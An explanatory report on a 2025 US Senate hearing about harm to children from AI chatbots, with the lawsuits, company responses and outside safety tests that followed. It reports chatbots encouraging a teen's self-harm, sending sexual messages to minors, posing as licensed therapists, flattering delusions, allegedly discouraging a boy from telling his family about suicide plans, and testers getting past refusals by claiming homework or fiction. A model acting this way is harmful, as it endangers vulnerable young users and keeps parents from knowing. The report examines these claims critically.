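# The US Senate hearing "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots" (16 September 2025)

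## Why was the hearing called, and which companies stayed away?

"Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots" was a hearing held by the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on 16 September 2025. The subcommittee's chair, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, and its senior Democrat, Dick Durbin of Illinois, led an hour and three quarters of testimony on harm to children. None of the five witnesses came from an AI company. Three were parents: a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, Megan Garcia of Florida and Matthew Raine of California. The other two were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media and technology, and the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists seven senators as present: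 the Republicans Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Katie Britt, and the Democrats Durbin, Amy Klobuchar, Richard Blumenthal and Peter Welch.

Witnesses at a Senate hearing speak under oath, so knowingly lying is a crime, and their testimony becomes a public record that lawmakers can use when they write bills. Senators cannot use a hearing to find a company liable, award damages or change the law, and, unlike in a trial, no lawyer for the accused cross-examines the witnesses. At this hearing, each witness had five minutes to speak, senators asked questions in seven-minute rounds, and more questions followed in writing. The parents' statements about the companies are sworn testimony, but they remain allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

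### Chatbots and companions

An AI chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. It uses a language model, which is software that learns to produce text by processing huge amounts of it. An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Some are made for this purpose, while others are general-purpose chatbots that users start treating this way.

The three products at issue differ on this point. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant for people aged 13 and over, and Raine said his family had thought it was a study tool. Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies, offers conversations with invented characters and imitations of celebrities, so companionship is nearly the whole product. According to Doe, Apple's app store rated it suitable from age 12 in 2023. Meta AI is Meta's assistant, built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Teenagers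 get it with their accounts, and Torney told the senators that parents could not turn it off.

In 2025, nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from the Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress.

### The year before the hearing

In the autumn of 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, and Doe sued the same defendants over harm to hers. *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025) recounts that by the time Garcia testified, the court had let her pursue product liability claims, which can require a manufacturer to pay for harm from a defective product or a missing warning. The court had also held that Google could be liable as the maker of a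 component, because it supplied cloud infrastructure. This early ruling let the case continue but did not decide who was right.

In April 2025 Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to Meta about a Wall Street Journal report that its chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with minors. At the hearing Blackburn read out the response of an unnamed Meta spokesman, who had called the use in question "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta's internal guidelines had also leaked, and Hawley quoted them at the hearing. Under those guidelines it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and acceptable to describe a child's attractiveness. Keesing and Sunderland noted that the only limit was on calling preteens sexually desirable.

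The guidelines are the strongest documentary evidence Hawley had against any company. They make the word "hypothetical" hard to accept, because someone at Meta had thought about such conversations closely enough to write rules for them, but they do not show how often the conversations happened. Hawley acknowledged that Meta had by then said it would revise its rules and add new limits. In August he opened an investigation of the company, and a bipartisan group of senators that included Klobuchar sent it a letter of concern.

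On 26 August Raine and his wife Maria sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. The dispute had mostly concerned companion apps and Meta, and the lawsuit extended it to a general assistant. OpenAI announced it would add parental controls. According to Hawley, two Meta whistleblowers had testified in the same room the week before the hearing that the company suppressed research on harm to children.

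The last step before the hearing came on 11 September, when the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, announced orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The agency can use these 6(b) orders to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of companion bots, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *AI companion bots* (2025). The commissioners approved the orders 3–0.

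The FTC (2025) asked the companies how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell parents about risks, how they enforce their age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported that the companies had 45 days from delivery to answer.

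The commission does not appear to have published any findings from the study by early December 2026. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed a separate investigation, which can lead to penalties, into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarised the CBS and ABC reports, noted that neither described the specific conduct under examination, so there is no sign yet that the investigation grew out of the chatbot study.

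### Profit, tobacco and brakes

Hawley said the reason for the harm was profit. He argued that companies gain when users stay longer and hand over more data, so they knowingly build chatbots that use emotional attachment and sexual content to keep teenagers talking. He did not expect the companies to stop because senators asked them to, so he wanted to let victims and their parents sue. He said it was his "firm belief" that the companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury".

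The first half of this claim is plausible, but the hearing did not prove it. The Meta guidelines show what the company was willing to permit, but not why, and nobody produced a document that tied a chatbot's behaviour toward a child to a revenue target. The experts' answers also shifted with the question. Torney agreed with Hawley that the companies were farming engagement by design, but when Blumenthal asked whether anyone deliberately releases a product that encourages self-harm, Torney talked about guardrails that fail and systems that tend to agree with the user. Prinstein also brought up engagement, but he traced the harmful material to training data from across the internet, including forums that encourage self-injury.

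A company can want long conversations without wanting harmful ones. This weakens Hawley's account of motive more than the case for his remedy, because a product liability claim does not generally require proof that the maker intended harm. The best evidence on motive would probably be the companies' answers to the FTC's question about how they monetise engagement, which are not public.

Durbin also argued for lawsuits, citing the fight against tobacco. When he began fighting the tobacco companies, he said, 25 percent of children in grade schools used their products, and now fewer than 5 percent do. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, was preparing a bill, the AI LEAD Act, to let people sue AI companies in federal court. "If you put a price on this conduct, it'll change," he told the parents. But his account of tobacco supports a broader approach than lawsuits, because he credited a long run of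 battles, including a ban on smoking in aeroplanes, and did not single out lawsuits. Chatbots also have uses that cigarettes lack, as Blumenthal and Klobuchar both acknowledged.

Of the three comparisons, Blumenthal's was the most relevant to the law. He argued that a chatbot is a product, like a toaster or a car, and that this one is defective, like a car with bad brakes. He was answering two defences. One is that a chatbot is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The other is that better parents would have prevented the harm, which he likened to blaming a driver for hitting a tree when the brakes failed.

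The comparison with brakes is weak because engineers agree on what a working brake does, but no similar standard exists for how a chatbot should answer a distressed 15-year-old. Raine disputed the claim that the problem is too hard. He said ChatGPT already shuts down discussion of some politically sensitive topics, so OpenAI could make it do the same for suicide and self-harm.

### Whom Hawley invited

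Hawley was fairly vague about the invitations. In his opening statement he said that "we've invited representatives from the companies" and that he had directly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone. Later he spoke of having asked "Meta and other corporate executives". He named no other person or company. The record therefore shows that Meta was invited. OpenAI and Character Technologies probably were too, but the record doesn't confirm it.

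The day after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley's office stated in *ICYMI* (2025) that Zuckerberg had declined the opportunity to testify. Neither that press release nor the hearing record contains a reason from Meta or any other company. Hawley's own explanation was that the companies "don't want any accountability". Character Technologies and OpenAI may have stayed away because they were defending lawsuits by parents who testified, and a company's lawyers will seldom want an executive to answer questions under oath in that position. This explanation fits Meta less well, since none of the three parents had sued it.

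Blackburn read out her office telephone number twice, told Meta's leaders to call, and said that otherwise "maybe we'll subpoena you". Unlike an invitation, a subpoena would not leave Meta free to decline.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it delivered

OpenAI made its case on its own website on the morning of the hearing. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), described three principles that he said conflict: privacy for users, freedom for adults to use ChatGPT as they wish, and protection for teenagers. He wrote that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for under-18s.

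OpenAI promised to build a system that would predict users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and apply the under-18 rules when in doubt. In some cases or countries, it might ask for identification. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers, or discuss suicide or self-harm with them even in creative writing. If a young user had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. A companion post, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), said that by the end of the month parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, block use at certain hours and be notified when the system detected acute distress.

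Hawley held up the post and remarked that it had "just coincidentally" come out that morning. He then asked Raine to recount an exchange in which, by Raine's account, ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from letting his family discover what he was planning. "That's the company," Hawley said, that was now promising to do better. Keesing and Sunderland had made a similar complaint a day earlier, that safety features arrive only after lawsuits, bad press or pressure from regulators. Hawley's rhetoric was effective, but the timing of a promise is weak evidence of whether the company will keep it, and there is now more than a year of evidence on that.

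OpenAI released what it had described. It presented the parental controls on 29 September 2025, a date inferred from Vaishnavi J's *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025). Age prediction followed in January 2026. On 18 August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are placed in it automatically if they give an age in that range or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Ortutay (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* that it restricts romantic or sexual chats and content about suicide and self-harm.

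The most thorough outside test of whether the teen mode works is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, Torney's organisation, which had asked Congress to restrict AI companions for minors. The institute also gets some of its funding from makers of the products it tests. Its researchers ran more than 4,000 prompts, repeating the same set before and after the August launch to see what the teen mode had changed.

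The testers rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. One safeguard, the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, held up well. But after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were warranted. Explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that the parental alert system sent two alerts across 450 prompts, and that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

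The result on age prediction is the hardest to reconcile with Altman's post. Test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Perhaps the system needs patterns of use that a tester's account does not reproduce. Even so, OpenAI had promised to favour safety when in doubt about a user's age, and a user saying he is 13 is a fair reason for doubt.

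*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a commentary on Brinsa's website about chatbot failures, describes a second test, by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group. In October 2026 the group's researchers opened four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. From each account they asked the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41 percent). They then followed up on the 71 safe answers for up to 20 minutes each, often by saying the question was for homework or fiction, and the number of harmful answers rose to 98 (82 percent).

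As Brinsa pointed out, neither figure estimates how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. The questions were deliberately hard, and the group's own researchers judged the answers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is fair if one counts conversations, but the failure rate is lower if one counts families. The British and Irish parent accounts each received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, while the American and Canadian accounts received none.

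OpenAI said it was reviewing this second set of findings and objected that the group does not apply its method consistently across AI products. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that when eight states sued the company that October, it called its protections "industry-leading" and said no system can be perfect. Both tests come from groups that campaign on the issue, but they used different accounts and questions and found the same weakness in parental alerts, the promised feature closest to what the Raines say they lacked.

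### The document requests

Two days after the hearing, Hawley widened his Meta investigation to five companies. He wrote to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, demanding all their communications about chatbot policies by 17 October 2025 (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). The FTC had sent orders to all five the week before, counting Google as part of Alphabet. It had also sent one to X.AI, which Hawley left out.

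Parts of the letter went further than the evidence. Hawley wrote that more than seventy percent of American children "are now using AI chatbots". The similar figure circulating that week, from a Common Sense Media survey, was that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. That figure covers a narrower age group and does not measure regular use. The letter's demand was more useful, because internal messages about why a company permitted romantic chats with children, or how it weighed safety against time spent in the app, could test his claim about profit in a way that the testimony could not. It is unclear what, if anything, the companies handed over.

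## What did the three parents say, and how have the companies answered?

No company sent a witness, so the parents' accounts went unchallenged at the hearing. The companies have answered elsewhere, mostly in court papers, and Character.AI also changed its product.

### Jane Doe

Doe, a mother of four from East Texas, had never spoken publicly about her case before. Her teenage son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023. Within months, she testified, the once sociable boy was having daily panic attacks, had stopped eating and washing, had lost 20 pounds and had harmed himself in front of his family. His parents had set screen time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media. At the time of the hearing, he was alive and had spent the previous six months in residential care under constant monitoring. Some journalists wrongly reported that all three children discussed at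 the hearing had died.

Doe found the conversations on her son's phone about six months after she noticed his first injuries. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, she said the chatbots had encouraged him to hurt himself, blamed his parents and turned him against the family's church. She also described sexual messages, some mimicking incest, and a message that called killing his parents an understandable response to screen limits.

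Doe's strongest evidence that the app caused her son's self-harm was the timing. She told Hawley that he had never harmed himself before, and that the injuries began at the same time as a chat in which a character raised the subject. But by her own account he was already isolated, depressed and anxious. A defence lawyer could argue that he turned to the app for company because he was in trouble, and Doe's lawyers could answer that he had been using it all along.

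Doe appears in court papers as A.F., and she attached her complaint to her written statement, *Testimony of A.F.* (2025). She and the parent of an 11-year-old filed the suit on 9 December 2024. They alleged that the app's data and design favoured sensational and violent replies, and asked the court to take the app offline until the company fixed it. They also argued that Character Technologies alone controls the characters. Users create the characters, so the company might otherwise try to pass responsibility to those users.

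The complaint includes an article from the news site Futurism with an early version of Character.AI's reply. The company said its staff moderated the hundreds of thousands of characters created each day, it was building a different experience for under-18s, and every chat included a reminder that the AI was not a real person. A psychologist had also told Doe that the chatbot wasn't real. When she asked whether it would matter more if a person had sent the messages, the answer was always an immediate yes.

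Doe told the senators she was not against AI. She asked for safety testing and independent certification before release, a children's online safety law that covers generative AI, and the right to sue a company in public court.

### The $100 dispute

The last request came from her own case. On 10 March 2025 Character Technologies asked the Texas court to compel arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge and jury. It argued that Doe's son had agreed to this by accepting the terms of service. Minors can often cancel their contracts, but the company wanted the arbitrator to decide whether that applied here. The parents answered that the clause was "buried" in the terms and could not bind children, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). They added that the defendants had left them no practical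 choice but to let an arbitrator rule on it.

Doe said the company had threatened her with years of appeals, then refused to take part once she filed for arbitration. She also said it made her son answer questions under oath while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him.

In her written statement, Doe said that the contract "caps Character.AI's liability at $100". Hawley described the cap as an offer when he asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and Doe said that was correct. Durbin and Blackburn then repeated his description. A cap limits what a family can recover if it wins, which is different from offering the family money to end the case.

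Character.AI denied both versions, telling the technology site Ars Technica that it had never offered Doe $100 or asserted that its liability to her was limited to that amount. The argument headings in its March motion are consistent with the denial, since they deal with whether the children were bound to arbitrate and none mentions a cap. But the company's terms do seem to include one. *Limitation of Liability and $100 Cap*, ConductAtlas' summary of the 2026 terms, puts the maximum at the greater of $100 and what the user paid, and notes that the terms rule out compensation for emotional distress.

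This is not conclusive, because Doe's son accepted an earlier version of the terms. Most likely, the contract had a cap, as Doe wrote, and the company had not invoked it. Hawley was probably mistaken that the company had made an offer, and Doe did not correct him.

### Megan Garcia

Garcia is a lawyer from Orlando whose eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. She testified that chatbots on Character.AI had sexually groomed him for months. Some posed as romantic partners and others as psychotherapists, falsely claiming to be licensed. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him it was an AI or that he should talk to a person, and the platform had no way to alert an adult. He had withdrawn to his bedroom and lost interest in hiking and fishing, and his grades had fallen.

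She blamed features that make a chatbot seem human: lifelike mannerisms, replies that mirror a child's emotions, and a memory that builds a psychological profile. She said sexual messages served the same purpose, because teenagers are curious about sex and stay in the conversation. She also accused Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, of rushing the app out. The Futurism article supports the claim about speed, quoting Shazeer in 2023 as saying that he wanted to "push this technology ahead fast" and that he had left Google for a startup because it could move faster. Neither remark shows that he expected children to be harmed.

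Garcia asked Congress for more than Doe did. She said chatbots in their current form are not safe for children, and she asked for age verification, which requires proof of age, to keep everyone under 18 off them. She also wanted companies to test products before release and to publish their own research on harm.

Sewell's mother learned through the lawsuit that he had written other messages in the minutes before he died, but she had not been allowed to read them. She told the senators that Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets. Her lawyers had read the messages and referred to them in court filings, so the company had not hidden them from the court. This sounds like a confidentiality order, which can let lawyers see material that their client cannot. Such orders are common for things like source code, but it is much harder to see what commercial secret a competitor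 could learn from these messages.

In court, Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. If a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, a court can hardly treat it as a product defect. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage, but the company could raise it again. Garcia accurately told senators that the court had rejected the defence "so far". Blumenthal said the First Amendment did not apply because companies offer chatbots for profit, but it also protects newspapers that are sold for profit.

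A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to ABC 17 News, so no higher court will rule on the point in her case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Doe's is almost certainly among them, since she had sued the same defendants in Texas. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) said the settlements were "in principle" and still needed final terms and court approval. The terms were not public when the settlements were first reported. About a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, said they would keep working together on youth safety.

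The settlements spared the families years of litigation and may have given them what they needed. But Garcia's was the first wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company, and because it settled, no jury will decide whether Character.AI caused her son's death. The settlements also leave open whether a child can be held to the app's arbitration clause and whether Google shares liability. Other families can still cite Conway's ruling, but it does not bind other courts.

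### Matthew Raine

Matthew and Maria Raine, who live in Orange County, California, opened their son Adam's phone about a week after he died in April 2025. They expected to find evidence of bullying or a dare gone wrong, but found months of conversations with ChatGPT. Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT had started as a homework helper and become Adam's closest companion, and that it had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, given him practical help in acting on them and drawn him away from his family. For the last month or so of his life, Adam had avoided his father, who thought Adam was angry with him.

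Raine thinks the cause was a design meant to keep people talking. In *Questions for the Record*, his answers to senators' written questions after the hearing, he pointed to ChatGPT's memory for personal details, its constant validation and the way it copied Adam's writing style. Adam's conversations grew longer as he became more vulnerable. That fits Raine's theory, but a simpler explanation is that Adam wrote more because he was in distress and the chatbot would answer.

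He also accused OpenAI of cutting months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to one week so it could beat Google to market. Raine's *Written Testimony* (2025) cites "public reporting" for this claim. If OpenAI did cut the testing short, the family would still have to connect that to Adam's death. His conversations ran for months, and a few more weeks of testing might not have reproduced similar ones.

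Raine's main demand was that OpenAI guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o. In his later answers, he asked Congress to make Altman testify, require safety testing and penalise companies that put children at risk. He wanted ChatGPT to have no conversations with minors about self-harm.

### 1,275 mentions and 100 referrals

Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, which implies that Adam mentioned it a little over 200 times. The count comes from the family's own analysis of the chats.

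OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It disputed what had caused Adam's death and pointed to his earlier problems. In passages quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, the company said ChatGPT had repeatedly refused to answer questions about self-harm and had directed Adam to loved ones, trusted people or crisis hotlines more than 100 times.

Both numbers can be right, because the family counted mentions of a word or topic and OpenAI counted one kind of response. The two counts probably overlap, since a message that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. If each of 100 referrals contained one mention, they would make up about 8 percent of the 1,275 mentions. We can't tell from either number what was in the rest of the messages. The six-to-one ratio also means less than it seems to, because ChatGPT tends to write much longer messages than its users do.

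Raine acknowledged the referrals in his written testimony, but called them "cursory" and said ChatGPT always carried on afterwards. He later added that many conversations had no referral, and that ChatGPT suggested a way past its refusals by asking whether Adam's question was for a piece of writing. He also said the warnings stopped over time. If the full record supports him, OpenAI's 100 referrals are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because they show that the system could recognise the danger and still continue.

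A court will have to decide whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, which neither count establishes. Under California law, the Raines must show that a defect in ChatGPT, or carelessness by OpenAI, was a substantial factor in his death. It need not be the only cause, so his earlier problems do not defeat the claim by themselves, but the family loses if he would have died anyway. OpenAI may also argue that suicide is an independent act that breaks the causal link between a product and a death. The family would answer that OpenAI could foresee the suicide. Raine believes the company's systems were flagging Adam's messages for self-harm, and internal records could confirm or refute that.

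The order of events will probably matter more than the totals. The exchange that Hawley asked about, in which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged Adam from letting his family find out, is the family's best evidence on causation because a different reply might have alerted a parent. Raine said that if ChatGPT had answered differently, "I believe Adam would be here today". Nobody can test that belief, and jurors would have to weigh it against Adam's history and the rest of the chats.

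### More families, and nine states

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 California suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage the questions they share. OpenAI supported this. Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. The law firm Edelson had filed both of their cases, while other lawyers had asked for the coordination. The order also paused every case until a new judge took over, which may have been reason enough for Raine to object.

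Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and in August he approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The number of suits had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There does not appear to be a trial date.

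Blumenthal asked at the hearing whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which is a central question in these cases. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If it wins on this point, the families can still argue negligence, but they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which strict product liability does not require.

In one of the newer suits, Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his 15-year-old son, Mathias, and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. Mathias died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction, so this case, unlike the Raines', could test what OpenAI did after the first lawsuits. It is unclear which of the new protections applied to Mathias's account.

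Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its product was safe when it was not, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove than the Raines' case, because a state can generally win without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages, but they filed separately, so courts in nine states, including Florida, could reach different conclusions.

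### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. It first limited these chats to two hours a day. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The main replacement for the chats was Stories, a feature in which the user makes choices as a plot unfolds.

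Character.AI said it had acted because of news reports and questions from regulators. Some were about what teenagers might see, and others were about how open-ended chat might affect them even if the content filters worked perfectly. The second concern is close to Garcia's argument that the harm lay partly in the relationship and not just in the sexual messages. The company did not concede that its chats had hurt anyone. It was still defending the families' lawsuits, and SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, was about to take effect, so it had several reasons to act besides the hearing.

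Character.AI uses age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking age, to find out who is under 18. It combines its own software, which estimates age from how people use the app, with tools from Persona, an identity-checking company. If a user's age is still unclear, Character.AI can ask for a face scan or an identity document.

It is unclear how well the ban works. The October 2026 tests of teen safeguards covered ChatGPT, not Character.AI. But Character.AI also estimates users' ages, so a teenager who enters a false birth date and behaves much like an adult might get through. Requiring proof of age from every user, as Garcia had asked, would close much of that gap, but adults would also have to hand over identity documents or face scans to use the app.

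## What evidence did the two experts bring, and how strong is it?

Each parent could speak about only one family, so Torney and Prinstein had to tell the senators how many other children might be at risk, and why. Torney brought a survey and a set of product tests, while Prinstein relied on decades of research on child development, little of it about chatbots.

### "Three in four teens"

Torney testified that "three in four teens are already using AI companions". The number comes from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, described in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the survey between 30 April and 14 May 2025. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 of the teenagers came from a randomly sampled panel and 341 from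 a panel that was not randomly sampled. Weighting can correct for only some of the differences between such groups.

Survey respondents answered the question "How often do you interact with AI companions?" Seventy-two percent had interacted with one at least once, 52 percent did so at least a few times a month, and 13 percent daily. Torney's phrase "already using" fits the 52 percent better than the 72 percent, although *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) gives both figures.

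The definition of companions was also broad. It covered "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", including ChatGPT when a teenager used it that way. It excluded homework helpers, but a teenager who had once chatted idly with ChatGPT could reasonably have said yes. When Robb and Mann asked how teenagers used or viewed companions, 46 percent said as a tool or program, 12 percent said for emotional or mental health support, and 9 percent said as a friend. The last two groups are much closer to the children discussed at the hearing.

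Torney's other figure, that only 37 percent of parents know their children are using AI, comes from an earlier survey, *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024). The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,045 pairs of parents and teenagers for it in March and April 2024, according to its page *Gen AI use for parents and teens*. The survey covered generative AI in general, so the figure does not show how many parents knew their children were using AI companions a year later. Torney gave both numbers in one sentence, and Britt then repeated them as if they described the same thing.

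Prinstein told the subcommittee in writing that over half of young people interact with chatbots at least a few times a month. He cited the same 2025 survey as Torney, so his figure does not independently confirm Torney's.

### What the test accounts found

Common Sense Media ran its product tests with Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine. Testers opened accounts as teenagers, wrote messages a troubled teenager might send, and judged the replies. The tests covered self-harm, eating disorders, sex, drugs and symptoms of psychosis. The products included Meta AI, Character.AI, Replika, Nomi, ChatGPT and the teen version of Google's Gemini.

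Torney reported that Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations, even when a message clearly referred to suicide or self-harm. In one conversation it joined in planning a suicide with the supposed teenager, and it brought up suicide and eating disorders unprompted in later conversations. Torney did not say how many conversations he based the one in five on, so it is hard to know how precise the figure is. He said The Washington Post had reviewed the testing and corroborated many of the results. This outside review matters because Common Sense Media was campaigning at the time for a law to ban AI companions for minors, as its press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) states.

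Other products failed in different ways. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis, Gemini called her supposed ability to see the future "truly remarkable". ChatGPT praised another tester's "Council of Gods" and promised never to take it away. Torney wrote that ChatGPT had also encouraged her to distrust her family, which somewhat overstates the transcript. ChatGPT asked whether she had talked to her mother about the council. When she replied that her mother didn't understand her but ChatGPT did, ChatGPT said it was glad.

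Torney put Meta and Character.AI "among the worst", but he gave no crisis response rate for any product except Meta AI. His ranking was a judgement about design, reach and conduct. Meta's AI characters appear among real people's accounts in Instagram messages, and the company had hired celebrities to make some of them more appealing. Character.AI's characters often claim to be real and to eat or sleep. In his later *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* (2025), he also put both companies in the lowest of three groups for cooperation with his organisation's tests. OpenAI and Google were in the highest group, so cooperation does not guarantee a safe product.

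According to Torney, Meta said it had fixed the problems, but his researchers were still getting harmful answers the night before the hearing. This is good evidence that the fix was not complete, but a few bad answers are too few to tell whether the one-in-five rate had improved.

Torney also complained that Meta's crisis communications team was the only part of the company to contact him, and said this "tells you everything about Meta's priorities". But he had sent Meta the findings two business days before publishing them, which gave a safety team little time to investigate. His complaint about access was stronger, because OpenAI's rules prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and Character.AI's prohibit some of what a tester must do to pose as a teenager. Torney therefore wanted legal protection for researchers who test products in good faith.

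### Prinstein's five concerns

Prinstein presented his concerns as conclusions from a health advisory that the American Psychological Association issued in 2025. An advisory is a professional body's judgement about existing research, so it gave his testimony authority but no new data. The advisory's central message was that young people need specific safeguards because AI systems designed for adults are inappropriate for them. The footnotes to his *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein* (2025) show what kind of research he relied on for each concern.

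Prinstein warned that talking toys could disrupt the bond between toddlers and their caregivers. That bond is well established as important, but the research behind this is about people. The closest studies he cites involve robots and a talking doll. One found that five-year-olds cared about their reputation with a robot. These studies make it plausible that a toy can influence a child, but they do not show damage to attachment, and Prinstein called the consequences "unknown, but likely damaging". He also told senators that almost half of young children interact with AI daily. In his written statement, that figure is for voice assistants, not chatbots in toys.

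**Teenagers' sensitivity to approval.** The brain's response to social rewards develops early in puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses, matures only in the mid-twenties. Prinstein argued that chatbots exploit this gap with constant praise, so teenagers miss the small conflicts with friends that teach empathy and compromise, and may have worse health and relationships as adults. His evidence on the brain includes a study of social media "likes", and his evidence on adult life comes from research on friendship. He also cited a 2025 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree, but that research is on the models, not teenagers.

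The argument also depends on what chatbots replace. Prinstein wrote that every hour with a chatbot is an hour not spent developing social skills with people. That is true only if the teenager would otherwise have spent the hour with people, not watching videos alone. In Robb and Mann's survey, 80 percent of AI companion users spent more time with friends than with AI companions. Another 6 percent spent less, and displacement could still be serious for them.

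His claim that many young people trust AI more than their parents or teachers has the weakest support. Judging by their titles, the two works in the footnote are about social media and early childhood. The survey did not include that comparison, but half the teenagers distrusted AI companions' advice and only 23 percent trusted it "quite a bit" or "completely".

Much of the evidence for the concern about personal data is in the companies' terms of service, so it doesn't depend on a theory of the adolescent brain. Robb and Mann quote Character.AI's terms from June 2025, which gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and commercialise what users wrote. About a quarter of companion users said they had shared personal information. Prinstein also warned that the data could one day affect young people's jobs or insurance, but this is a prediction, and he gave no example of it happening.

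**Deepfakes.** The works Prinstein cites on deepfakes are about fake sexual images of real people, which can cause severe distress. These images involve a different technology and a different kind of harm, so the works are not evidence that conversations with chatbots are dangerous.

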